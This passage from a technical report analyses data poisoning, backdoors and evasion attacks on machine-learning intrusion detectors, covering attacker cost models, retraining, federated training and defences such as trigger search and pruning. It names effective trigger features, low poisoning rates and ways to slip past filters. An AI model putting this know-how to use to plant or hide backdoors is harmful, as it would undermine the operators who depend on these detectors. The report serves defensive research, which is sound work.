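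Expected escapes are also the wrong measure if a single alarm can end the intrusion. Suppose an intrusion has ten flows, all of which must escape, and each escapes independently. The chance of success is 0.947¹⁰, or 58%, with a working backdoor and 0.737¹⁰, or 5%, with the perturbation. Even if a failed backdoor is useless, planting one is the better choice whenever p is above about 8%. Flows from the same intrusion resemble one another, so they probably don't escape independently, and the real advantage would be smaller.

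Costs matter too. Suppose each escaping attack is worth $100 to the attacker. Preparing an evasion attack costs $1,000 and trying to plant a backdoor costs $10,000. After that, each attack with a trigger or a universal perturbation costs $5 in extra traffic and delay. A tailored perturbation costs $25 per attack because it needs its own search, and it has the same escape rate as the universal one. For N attacks, the expected profits in dollars are:

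- Backdoor: N(94.7p − 5) − 10,000
- Universal perturbation: N(73.7 − 5) − 1,000
- Tailored perturbation: N(73.7 − 25) − 1,000

The table shows roughly how many attacks it takes before the backdoor becomes more profitable, again assuming that a failed backdoor lets nothing through.

| Chance of planting the backdoor | Attacks needed to beat a universal perturbation | Attacks needed to beat a tailored perturbation |
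|---|---|---|
| 100% | 430 | 220 |
| 90% | 780 | 290 |
| 80% | 4,300 | 410 |
| 70% | Never | 710 |
| 50% | Never | Never |

An attacker who plans only 100 attacks would lose about $1,000 with a backdoor that was certain to work, but make about $5,900 with a universal perturbation. Severi and colleagues' cost argument also depends heavily on the kind of evasion, as the two right-hand columns show. At an 80% chance of success, replacing the tailored perturbation with a universal one raises the number of attacks needed more than tenfold.

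An attacker who can tell that the backdoor has failed can do better by switching to the universal perturbation. If checking takes no effort and carries no risk, a 50% chance that the backdoor works is enough to make poisoning worthwhile after about 900 attacks. In practice, the attacker would probably have to send an attack with the trigger and wait for a reaction, and might lose the hijacked machine.

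All of these attacks must also happen while the backdoor still works. At ten attacks a day, an attacker with a 90% chance of planting the backdoor would need it to last 78 days to do better than with a universal perturbation.

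## What happens to each attack when the detector keeps learning?

After a detector goes into service, users install new applications and attackers adopt new tools. The CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, added a record 48,185 entries in 2025, according to Ariffin and colleagues. A model trained on last year's traffic gets worse at labelling this year's, so operators retrain their detectors. Retraining can undo an evasion that worked before, because it shifts the model's decision boundary. It also adds new training data, which gives an attacker a chance to insert poisoned examples.

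The earlier detector used the score z = 6r − 4m − 1, where r is the packet rate and m the average packet size. The attacker got a flood past it by lowering r from 0.8 to 0.49 and raising m from 0.2 to 0.51, which brought the score to −0.1, below the alarm threshold of 0. If attacks with larger packets then appear and retraining changes the score to 6r − 3m − 1, the same altered flood scores 0.41 and sets off an alarm. But an attacker who knows the new formula only has to change each feature by 0.36 instead of 0.31 to get below zero again. The update therefore helps the operator mainly until the attacker learns the new formula.

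### Evasion with yesterday's knowledge

elShehaby and Matrawy measured how quickly such knowledge goes stale. They trained a neural network, a convolutional network and an SVM on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far. The retraining data contained no altered flows. The attacker had full access to one day's model and used its gradients to alter feature rows. The table gives the escape rates for PGD against that day's model and the next two. All three models caught practically every attack flow before the alteration.

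| Model | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A single update removed most of the attack's success, but an update may help less on a real network. This dataset's recordings contain different kinds of attack on different days, so each update probably changed the models more than an ordinary day's traffic would. The SVM's complete recovery is surprising because a linear SVM gives each feature one weight, and retraining on overlapping data wouldn't normally reverse many of these weights.

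The researchers also altered benign flows, so the damage on the first day looks greater than an attacker could cause. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58%, although it still caught 92% of attacks. Judging by these figures, it flagged about three quarters of the altered benign flows.

elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind perturbations, which don't depend on the model. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested such changes on real packets from an organisation with more than 300 machines. They used 48 detectors weakened by drift, over periods of eight days and four years. The perturbations generally lowered detection further, but some of them backfired and made the attack easier to catch.

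Few other studies combine the two problems. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, notes that research on drift and research on evasion have developed largely separately.

### When both sides adapt

Operators can also retrain on altered traffic once they find it. In *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024) retrained a spam filter this way while it was under attack, and its accuracy rose from 69% to over 88% after three retraining sessions.

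In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) pitted two programs against each other on network traffic. One altered malicious packets, for example by changing their time-to-live or adding segment information, and the other chose how to update the detector. The detector's accuracy rose by 30% after two or three updates with only 25 to 30 samples each.

Gains from retraining, like the one *DEMGAN* reported, may not last if the attacker adapts too. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) tested this with generators, which are programs that produce altered malware. After retraining on the altered samples, a random forest detector caught all of them. The attacker then retrained each generator against the updated detector, which caught only 0.29% of the new samples from Mal-D2GAN's own generator and 17% of those from an older one, MalGAN, but still caught all of those from a third, Mal-LSGAN. Retraining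 the generators required access to the updated detector, which is easier to get for a published antivirus program than for a detector inside someone else's network.

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) pads and delays the first packets of a connection so that a censor's classifier mistakes a blocked application for a particular allowed one. Up to 85.7% of the altered traffic passed classifiers that didn't adapt. After four rounds in which both sides retrained, 43.5% passed, compared with 17.8% for the best competing method.

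These rates come from a setting where NetGuise has all the early packets before it alters any of them. When it had to make each change before receiving the next packet, its average success rate against classifiers that didn't adapt was only 33.2% on one dataset and 5.6% on another. The attacker also controls both ends of the connection, which is more realistic for someone avoiding censorship than for someone attacking a stranger's server.

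### How poisoned traffic gets into an update

One of the update methods in Rivas and colleagues' experiment is pseudo-labelling, in which the detector treats its own confident predictions as correct labels. This saves analysts' time, but it could also turn evasion into poisoning. If the detector confidently labels an altered attack benign, the update will train the next model to label similar traffic benign.

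*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a related risk. Operators look for traffic that differs from the old training data so that the model can learn about new applications. A poisoned flow may also look new, in which case the drift detector selects it for retraining. Drift detectors that monitor the model's error rate can miss a clean-label poisoned flow, because the model may label it correctly. Those that compare whole batches of traffic may overlook a few poisoned flows among many harmless new ones.

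Yudin and colleagues therefore tried to distinguish poisoned traffic from traffic that was merely new. Their detector converted the raw bytes of a connection into a small image and classified it with a convolutional network. They put a 100-byte trigger into the packet contents of 5% of the benign training samples and left the labels correct. To simulate drift, they also excluded one application or botnet from training.

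The attack's success rate was 77% to 86% in the eight poisoned models used. These eight were selected from twelve trained models because their rates were above 75%, so the results don't show how often the attack works.

The proposed filter replaces some of the most influential bytes in a sample with bytes from random malware and measures the change in the model's raw score for "malicious". If the new bytes destroy the trigger that made the model classify the sample as benign, the score should change sharply. With 100 bytes replaced, the average change was about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail traffic that the model had never seen, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best threshold was between 140% and 160%, close to the Gmail average, so an operator using it could discard much of the new traffic that the model was being updated to learn.

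An earlier filter, DUBIOUS, handled drift less well. It caught 96% of poisoned samples, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly because of false alarms on benign traffic. On the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, its error rate was 72%. In a separate test on Android malware, the drift detector CADE couldn't reliably separate poisoned from drifting samples.

Yudin and colleagues started with models that already had a backdoor, as a worst case for the defender, and tested whether the filter could recognise the trigger. Despite the paper's title, they did not follow a backdoor through retraining, or measure how many poisoned samples a drift detector would select or how many updates the attacker would need.

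### What an update keeps

Whether a backdoor survives depends on what the operator carries over from one model to the next. Suppose the old training set had 100 poisoned flows among 100,000, and the operator has now collected 100,000 clean ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Update method | Poisoned flows in the new training data | Starts from the old model? |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on new flows | 0 of 100,000 | No |
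| Train from scratch on all flows | 100 of 200,000, or 0.05% | No |
| Continue training on new flows | 0 of 100,000 | Yes |
| Continue training on new flows and a stored 10% of old ones | About 10 of 110,000, or 0.009% | Yes |

Training from scratch on new flows is the only one of these methods that is certain to remove the backdoor, but it also discards examples of older attacks. Continuing to train on clean flows may leave the backdoor in place, because flows without the trigger do little to change how the model responds to the trigger. However, neural networks trained only on new data tend to lose what they learned before (catastrophic forgetting), so the backdoor might disappear too.

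Methods that prevent forgetting may therefore also protect the backdoor. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* argues that a store of old examples repeatedly exposes the model to any poisoned ones, and that methods which limit changes to important weights may preserve those behind the backdoor. The paper doesn't test this over a long series of updates. Ariffin and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo, Kumar and Tourani in which backdoors persisted through later training even though the attacker had compromised only one stage.

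### Poisoning the stored examples

In an August 2026 study, Ariffin and colleagues attack the store itself. Their detector is a transformer, a neural network that interprets each feature of a flow in light of the others. They trained it on eight classes of CIC-IDS2017 traffic in four successive stages, with two classes in each. Its final accuracy on all eight classes was 0.5% without stored examples and 99.94% when it also trained on a stored 10% of each earlier class.

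The attacker can write to the store but can't read or change the model's parameters. In the backdoor attack, the attacker changes timing features, such as the mean and maximum gap between packets, in some stored examples and labels those examples benign. In label flipping, the attacker gives every stored example a wrong label chosen at random. The "budget" of 1%, 5% or 10% is the share of each class's training flows in the store, not the poisoning rate as defined earlier. The macro-F1 score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eight classes.

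| Budget | Accuracy, labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoor | Macro-F1, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9957 | Not applicable |
| 1% | 0.0053 | 0.9992 | 0.9679 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.0052 | 0.9982 | 0.9047 | 95.1% to 100% |
| 10% | 0.0052 | 0.9776 | 0.8933 | 95.6% to 100% |

The last column leaves out the three impossible estimates above 100%, so it has only one usable result for the 1% budget.

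Label flipping made the detector useless, and its final accuracy was about the same as that of a detector with no store. The two classes in the last stage make up 0.52% of the test flows, so the model apparently recognised those and mislabelled nearly everything else. The comparison with the backdoor is uneven, though, because label flipping corrupted the entire store and the backdoor corrupted only part of it.

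Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97 with the backdoor, and even the fall to 0.9776 probably overstates the damage to clean traffic, because the test set also contained triggered flows. These counted as errors whenever the detector classified them as benign. If the test script put the trigger into 10% of the test flows of each targeted class, about 4,900 flows carried it, which would account for nearly all of the roughly 5,000 extra errors. The same calculation roughly fits the other two budgets.

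The macro-F1 score fell more, but it would be an unreliable warning. One version of the detector scored only 0.9283 without any attack, partly because some classes have very few examples. Heartbleed, for instance, has two test flows, so one mistake can noticeably change the average.

Write access to the store is a strong assumption, because the attacker would need to break into the store or the labelling system that feeds it. An attacker who can only send traffic, like the one in Severi and colleagues' study, would depend on the operator storing the poisoned traffic with a benign label.

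The study also doesn't show how long a backdoor lasts, because the attacker poisoned the store again after each stage. Ariffin and colleagues didn't test the backdoor in their more realistic setup, where new benign traffic arrives at every stage. They used one dataset and tried no defences.

### Many organisations training one model

Some organisations want to train a detector together without sharing their traffic, so they use federated training. A central server sends the current model to each participant. The participants train it on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters. The server averages these changes, applies them to the model and starts another round.

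Keeping participants' data private makes poisoning easier, because the server can't inspect the data behind an update. Suppose ten participants have equal weight, and one trains on poisoned data and lowers the parameter for the trigger by 5 while the others don't change it. The average change is −0.5, so the backdoor grows a little each round unless honest updates counteract it. An attacker who could alter the update itself might multiply it by ten to cancel the averaging.

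In *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk (2024) assumes a weaker attacker who can change only their own training data. He split part of UNSW-NB15 into 1,000 sets of 82 flows, one for each potential participant. The malicious participants set a trigger feature to its highest value and labelled the flows benign. Merzouk ran each experiment 100 times, with 100 rounds of training, and varied the trigger feature, the number of trigger features, the number of participants and how many of them were malicious.

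The choice of feature mattered most when only one of ten participants was malicious, with average success rates ranging from 17% for a time-to-live feature to 99.99% for the connection state CON. But over 64% of attack flows given the state CON also got past a clean model, so poisoning added at most 36 percentage points. An attacker may also be unable to change the connection state without changing the attack, as with Jang and colleagues' flag.

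The attacker could make up for weak features by combining them. The attack's success rate rose from 38% with one weak feature to 99% with six. Accuracy on clean traffic also rose, from 79.3% to 81.4%, perhaps because combining features made the trigger easier to tell apart from ordinary traffic.

The total number of participants made little difference when the malicious share was the same. With a trigger based on the rate of incoming data, the attack's success rate was 63% to 65% when 10% of participants were malicious, whether there were 20 participants or 500. When 20% were malicious, it was 96% to nearly 100%. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean traffic. When 40% of participants were malicious, accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points, which could alert the server.

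The attack's success rate also changed over the course of training. It started high, when the model had little training, then fell until about round 20 as the model learned from honest participants. It rose until round 40, levelled off, and rose again after round 60. Merzouk suggests that an attacker should wait for this last increase before using the trigger. The malicious participants took part throughout, so these results don't show how long the backdoor lasts after they leave.

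In later work, backdoors were harder to exclude from federated training than crude poisoning. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants flipped labels in its CIC-IDS2017 data, and the shared model's accuracy remained stable. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, both with plain averaging and with the paper's own filter for suspicious updates. The poisoned updates were small and closely resembled the filter's reference.

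The averaging method can determine whether the backdoor works. In *PVBRF-ID*, a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging, cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%. With another method, multi-Krum, the backdoor worked every time in five of ten runs and almost never in the other five. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, found that trigger size also matters. On three intrusion datasets, strong triggers succeeded about 95% of the time, and none of the defences they tested reduced that rate. Their own method held the success rate of a small trigger to 10%.

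### After the attacker stops

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack ends in which its success rate stays above 50%. Some backdoors fade quickly by that measure. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which isn't specific to intrusion detection, the success rate was at least 50% for only one to ten rounds after the attack. A weaker effect lasted much longer, with a success rate of at least 25% for 272 to 387 rounds.

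*DOPA* (2025) reports far longer-lasting backdoors on image data. A backdoor planted by a single malicious participant stayed close to 100% effective over 2,000 rounds under several defences, and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds with a trimmed mean.

This difference could decide whether poisoning is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 90% chance of planting a backdoor needed it to work for 78 days to justify the effort. If the participants train one round a day, the success rate of a backdoor like those in *STAIN-FL* would drop below 50% within ten days of the attacker's last update, while a backdoor like *DOPA*'s could last for years.

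## Can defenders find or remove a planted trigger?

Two simple checks described earlier in this report failed. An isolation forest missed nearly all the poisoned windows in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, and activation clustering did not isolate the triggered attacks in *PCAP-Backdoor*. More elaborate methods have done better, but researchers have rarely tested them against an attacker who knows about them.

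### Screening the training data

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10 million training flows are poisoned, a rate of 0.001%. A screen that recognises 99% of poisoned flows and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 99 poisoned flows and about 100,000 clean ones. No analyst could check them all, but the operator could discard them and train on the rest. How much this would harm the detector depends on what it would have learned from the discarded clean flows.

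Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, built a screen of this kind against the 2023 attack on flow classifiers. It needs no data that the operator knows to be clean, and it works as follows:

1. Train a decision tree and keep only the features that matter most to it, since an effective trigger probably uses them. For network traffic, this left 4 of about 1,100 features.
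2. Cluster the rows labelled benign by these features. Poisoned rows share the trigger's values, so they should end up in a few small clusters.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it and all the rows labelled malicious.
4. Compute the model's average loss on each remaining cluster, add the clusters with the lowest loss to the training set and retrain. Each round adds 5% of the clusters, until 80% are in.
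5. Discard the remaining clusters (filtering), or overwrite their most important features with values from accepted rows (patching).

The nightly backups from the earlier example show why the loss is informative. They were benign flows with high packet rates, and they carried the trigger. A model that hasn't trained on them might score them 0.98. Since they are labeled "benign", their loss would be −ln(1 − 0.98), or 3.9, while an ordinary benign flow with a score of 0.02 has a loss of only 0.02. The screen would therefore discard the backups. But it might also discard them if they had no trigger, and the finished detector could then raise a false alarm every night.

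The table gives the results for gradient boosting on the CTU-13 botnet data.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Success after filtering | F1 after filtering | Success after patching | F1 after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 85.93% | 0.00% | 90.61% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 94.84% | 10.95% | 93.19% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 95.43% | 9.75% | 93.37% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 87.13% | 9.30% | 92.64% |
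| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 96.50% | 10.95% | 95.27% |

In the 2023 study, filtering nearly eliminated the backdoor but sometimes left the F1 score about ten points below the clean model's 95.9%. The loss didn't grow with the poisoning rate, so it probably depended on which clean clusters the filter discarded. Patching lowered the F1 score less but let more attacks through. It could fail completely on Windows malware, where at 2% poisoning the attack succeeded 68% of the time after patching and 59% without any defence.

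The "generated" trigger, which imitates benign traffic, got more poisoned windows through the screen. Severi and colleagues also report that it had a "strong adversarial example effect" on the neural network, meaning that it got attacks past an unpoisoned model. Part of its success rate of more than 70% in the 2023 study therefore came from ordinary evasion, which screening the training data cannot prevent.

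Other defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against very few poisoned examples. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so one poisoned example can change only one vote. With 250 parts, it could guarantee that the prediction would stay the same for half the images in a standard dataset if the attacker inserted or removed at most nine training examples. Severi and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for security products because they make the model much less accurate.

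### Searching the trained model for a trigger

An operator who buys a finished detector may have no training data to screen. Bachl and colleagues suggest plotting how the detector's output depends on each feature. For a partial dependence plot, the operator sets feature i to the same value w in every row and averages the scores:

PDP_i(w) = average of f(x with feature i set to w) over all rows x.

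In their backdoored neural network, the average score fell sharply when the standard deviation of the time-to-live (TTL) was small but not zero. That feature should hardly affect the result, so the drop was suspicious. However, the average TTL also had a strong effect, because of the test-bed accident described earlier. An analyst can see from the plot that the model relies on an odd feature, but cannot tell whether someone planted that dependence.

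Spelter and colleagues automated this kind of search. They first planted backdoors in a neural network with five hidden layers, trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacks they used were botnet traffic, password guessing, denial of service and distributed denial of service. Timing features made the best triggers. Total or maximum gaps between packets gave success rates close to 100% at very low poisoning rates, while packets per second usually required more poisoned data.

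The 0.001% poisoning rate mentioned earlier is the paper's headline result, but it isn't enough for every trigger. In the password-guessing test that the paper later uses for pruning, the success rate was 28% at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. Combining features could make a trigger much more effective. A trigger made of two packet-rate features succeeded almost every time, even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. With another pair, flow duration and the total time between outgoing packets, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

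Spelter and colleagues changed feature values instead of sending traffic, and some of their triggers would be hard to produce in real traffic. Several use the timing of reply packets, which an attacker who connects to a victim's server can't fully control.

To find a trigger, defenders can take flows that the model labels as attacks and change one feature at a time. They add a fixed amount to the feature, or replace it with a fixed value or with values from real benign flows. For each feature, they record the smallest change that makes the model label a set share of the flows, such as 80%, as benign.

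This search alone is misleading, because even clean models are sensitive to some features. In one test, the search ranked the poisoned feature, reply packets per second, only 21st. Fooling the model through this feature took a change of 4.0, compared with 0.48 for the top-ranked feature, which nobody had poisoned.

They therefore compare the suspect model with a baseline, a second network of the same design. They train it by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour, on a small set of data they trust. They then run the search on both models and calculate two differences for each feature: d for the smallest change needed, and s for the highest success rate. Dividing each by its largest value across all features gives d′ and s′, which lie between 0 and 1. The feature's score is

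(d′ + s′ + √(d′² + s′²)) / 3.

| Poisoned feature | Its score | Its rank | Highest score of any other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 1.070 | 1st | 0.667 |
| Reply packets per second | 0.986 | 1st | Not given |
| Total gap between reply packets | 0.889 | 2nd | 0.914 |

In the last row, the poisoned feature ranked below reply packets per second, which also depends on the pace of the replies. This contradicts the paper's statement that the poisoned feature consistently scored well above the others. An analyst who examined the top few features would still have found the trigger.

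The score can't show whether a model has a backdoor. The feature with the largest d always has a d′ of 1, so its score is at least (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.667, even if both models are clean. Spelter and colleagues report no comparison between a clean model and its baseline, which would show how high the scores get by chance. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

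The comparison also suggests that the baseline was easy to evade. When only flow duration was changed, the highest success rates on the poisoned and baseline models differed by only 16 percentage points. If the search reached its 80% target on the poisoned model, changing the duration also evaded the baseline at least 64% of the time, though perhaps with a larger change.

### Pruning and retraining

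Spelter and colleagues propose two ways to remove a backdoor once they have a likely trigger. In one, called sanitisation, an operator with the training data deletes or corrects the flows that match the trigger and trains a new model. They give no results for this method.

Defenders can instead prune the existing model. They compare how strongly each neuron responds to flows with and without the trigger, then set the weights of the most affected neurons to zero until the backdoor's success rate falls below a chosen limit. They then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on clean flows it hasn't seen. The table shows the results for password guessing.

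| Poisoning rate | Success before pruning | Success after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The exception is the lowest tested rate at which the backdoor had worked every time. Spelter and colleagues don't explain it or report repeated runs that would show whether it was due to chance.

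Bachl and colleagues had much less success with a similar network in 2019. Pruning did not remove their backdoor at all, and cutting too many neurons made the model less accurate. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only slightly and took more computation than training a new model. Combining the two methods noticeably weakened the backdoor only when they pruned just the first layer.

The difference may come from how the researchers chose which neurons to remove. Bachl and colleagues removed the neurons least active on clean traffic, but most neurons in their network served both clean traffic and the backdoor. Spelter and colleagues removed the neurons that responded to the trigger, which requires finding the trigger first. Random forests were easier to prune without knowing the trigger. On UNSW-NB15, removing little-used leaves still worked with a clean dataset only 0.25% the size of the training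 set.

Selective Amnesia needs far more clean data. It trains a neural network on random labels until the network loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on clean data. Severi and colleagues tried it on their botnet detector. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack, 5% cut its success rate from about 65% to 30%, and 10% still did not stop it completely. Clean data is expensive in this field because experts have to check the traffic.

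### Tracing the trigger's path through the network

The *Active Paths* method from earlier sections removes a backdoor without retraining. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application* at a military communications conference in May. It works on networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. An active path is a chain of weights that connects a feature to the output through neurons whose output isn't zero.

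Take an invented network with two neurons, where r is the packet rate and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not:

A = max(0, 5r − 1), B = max(0, 9t − 4), score = A − 2B.

An attack with r = 0.8 and no trigger gives A = 3, B = 0 and a score of 3, so the detector catches it. With the trigger, B rises to 5 and the score falls to −7. The path from t through B is active only when the trigger is present. If the defender sets the weight of 9 to zero, B stays at 0 and the score stays at 3 even with the trigger.

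For any one flow, the active part of such a network is a weighted sum, so the defender can calculate how much each feature contributes to the score. In the example, the trigger contributes −2 × 9, or −18. Høyheim and colleagues calculate these contributions for all flows the model labels benign, cluster flows with similar contributions, and compare each cluster with the largest one. An analyst then inspects the features that differ most.

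They tested the method on AIT-IDSv2, a dataset of 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company. They planted the TTL trigger described earlier in 1% of the data. The clustering separated the triggered flows from the rest almost perfectly. All 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster had the trigger's maximum TTL of 66, compared with 3 of 38,642 in the larger one.

They then removed the weights that the trigger's paths used between the TTL feature and the first hidden layer. The detector's catch rate for triggered attacks rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, while its rate for ordinary attacks fell only from 91.34% to 90.91%. With a trigger that used two TTL features, detection of triggered attacks rose from 0% to 90.48%, and detection of ordinary attacks didn't change.

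The method needs data that contains the trigger, though it doesn't need clean data. A rate of 1% also favors the defender. At the 0.001% rate in Spelter and colleagues' study, a dataset of this size would hold only about 19 triggered flows, and the removal step ignored any path that a cluster used 50 times or fewer. A defender could lower that threshold, but so few flows might not form a cluster. Høyheim and colleagues add that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental dependence on one feature, and that they tested it only on backdoors they had planted themselves.

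### Can anyone guarantee that a model has no backdoor?

Høyheim and colleagues cite an argument that such a guarantee is impossible. It comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which considers a client who pays an untrustworthy company to train a model. The company can add a hidden check for a digital signature. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter an input so that it passes the check and gets whatever label they want. A client who lacks the key and can only submit inputs can't find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, unless they can break the signature scheme.

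The client might notice the check by inspecting the model's weights. But for certain simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor in the random numbers used for training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then detect it, even with access to the weights and the training data.

This is a serious problem for an operator who buys a trained detector, but we can infer little from it about an attacker who can only poison the data and controls neither the weights nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoning would probably be detectable.

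Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a trigger planted through poisoned labels. Suppose that training on 500 labelled examples teaches a model to tell triggered inputs from others. A defender with 500 such examples can use the same training to get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. If the rule for telling triggered inputs from others is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it through poisoned labels either. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

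The defender must already have examples correctly identified as triggered, and getting them is the hard part for a network operator. The proof covers reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists. It applies only to backdoors introduced through the labels, as in dirty-label attacks, and not to attacks that rely on specially designed inputs.

### Do defences against evasion help?

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training. For each training example x, the defender finds the altered version x′ within a distance ε that the model handles worst, and trains on that version with the correct label y:

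minimise over θ the sum of max L(f_θ(x′), y), where x′ is within ε of x.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that image models trained this way responded to a trigger. They put the trigger, a small patch, on 5% of the training images and left the labels correct.

| Image dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
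|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training discourages a model from relying on features that small changes can alter. A bold patch is hard to alter this way, so the model relies on it more. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) favoured a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and so pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

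Weng and colleagues also report that two methods of screening training data worked worse with adversarial training. But they compared a clean-label attack on an adversarially trained model with a dirty-label attack on an ordinary one, so the type of attack may account for some of the difference.

Later results show that the trade-off isn't universal. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the outcome depends on the type and size of the changes used in training. When they trained with small changes to every pixel, raising the limit on those changes at first made the backdoor stronger, as in Weng and colleagues' study. Beyond a certain point, raising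 it made the backdoor weaker, but accuracy on clean images had by then fallen to about 70%. Training on images with slightly shifted pixels stopped patch triggers with less loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop a faint pattern blended into the whole image.

Gao and colleagues then combined both kinds of change. The average success rate of seven triggers on small photographs fell from 97% to 2.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 94% to 82%. Such a loss would probably be unacceptable in an intrusion detector, because most of its traffic is benign and even a small rise in errors would produce many false alarms.

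None of these experiments used network traffic. If the results carry over, the effect on a detector should depend on whether the features altered in the training examples include the trigger. A defender who alters only durations, packet counts and byte counts leaves the TTL unchanged, and might make the model rely on it more.

Removing easily manipulated features, as in Han and colleagues' evasion defence, is more promising because a trigger can't work through a feature the model doesn't use. Bachl and colleagues also advise against giving a detector every available feature, since their backdoor depended on several TTL features that the detector didn't need. It is harder to justify removing timing features, because they also help a detector recognise attacks.

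### Attackers who know the defence

The table compares what the main defences need and cost. The last row is for images and the others are for network traffic.

| Defence | Clean data needed | Performance on clean data | Tested against an attacker who knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering clusters of training data | None | F1 of 86% to 97% | No |
| Pruning leaves of a random forest | As little as 0.25% of the training set's size | Accuracy above 99% on UNSW-NB15 | No |
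| Comparison with a baseline, then pruning | A small trusted set for the baseline, and unseen clean flows for fine-tuning | Described as preserved, without figures | No |
| Removing active paths | None, but needs flows with the trigger | Attacks caught fell by at most 0.4 points | No |
| Combined adversarial training | None | Accuracy fell from 94% to 82% | Yes |

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defence papers they reviewed considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Few of the papers tested clean-label attacks, and over 73% used one of two easy image datasets. Abad and colleagues also tested representative defences themselves, and only one stopped the backdoors on ImageNet without ruining the model's accuracy.

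An attacker could adapt to the traffic defences by spreading the trigger over more features. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that mixing important and unimportant features might keep poisoned rows from clustering, though it would probably also weaken the attack. In Høyheim and colleagues' tests, each feature of the two-feature trigger stood out less than the one feature of the single-feature trigger. Spelter and colleagues' search changes only one feature at a time, so it could miss a trigger that works only when features change together. They showed that pairs of features make powerful triggers but report no search results for the models poisoned with those pairs.
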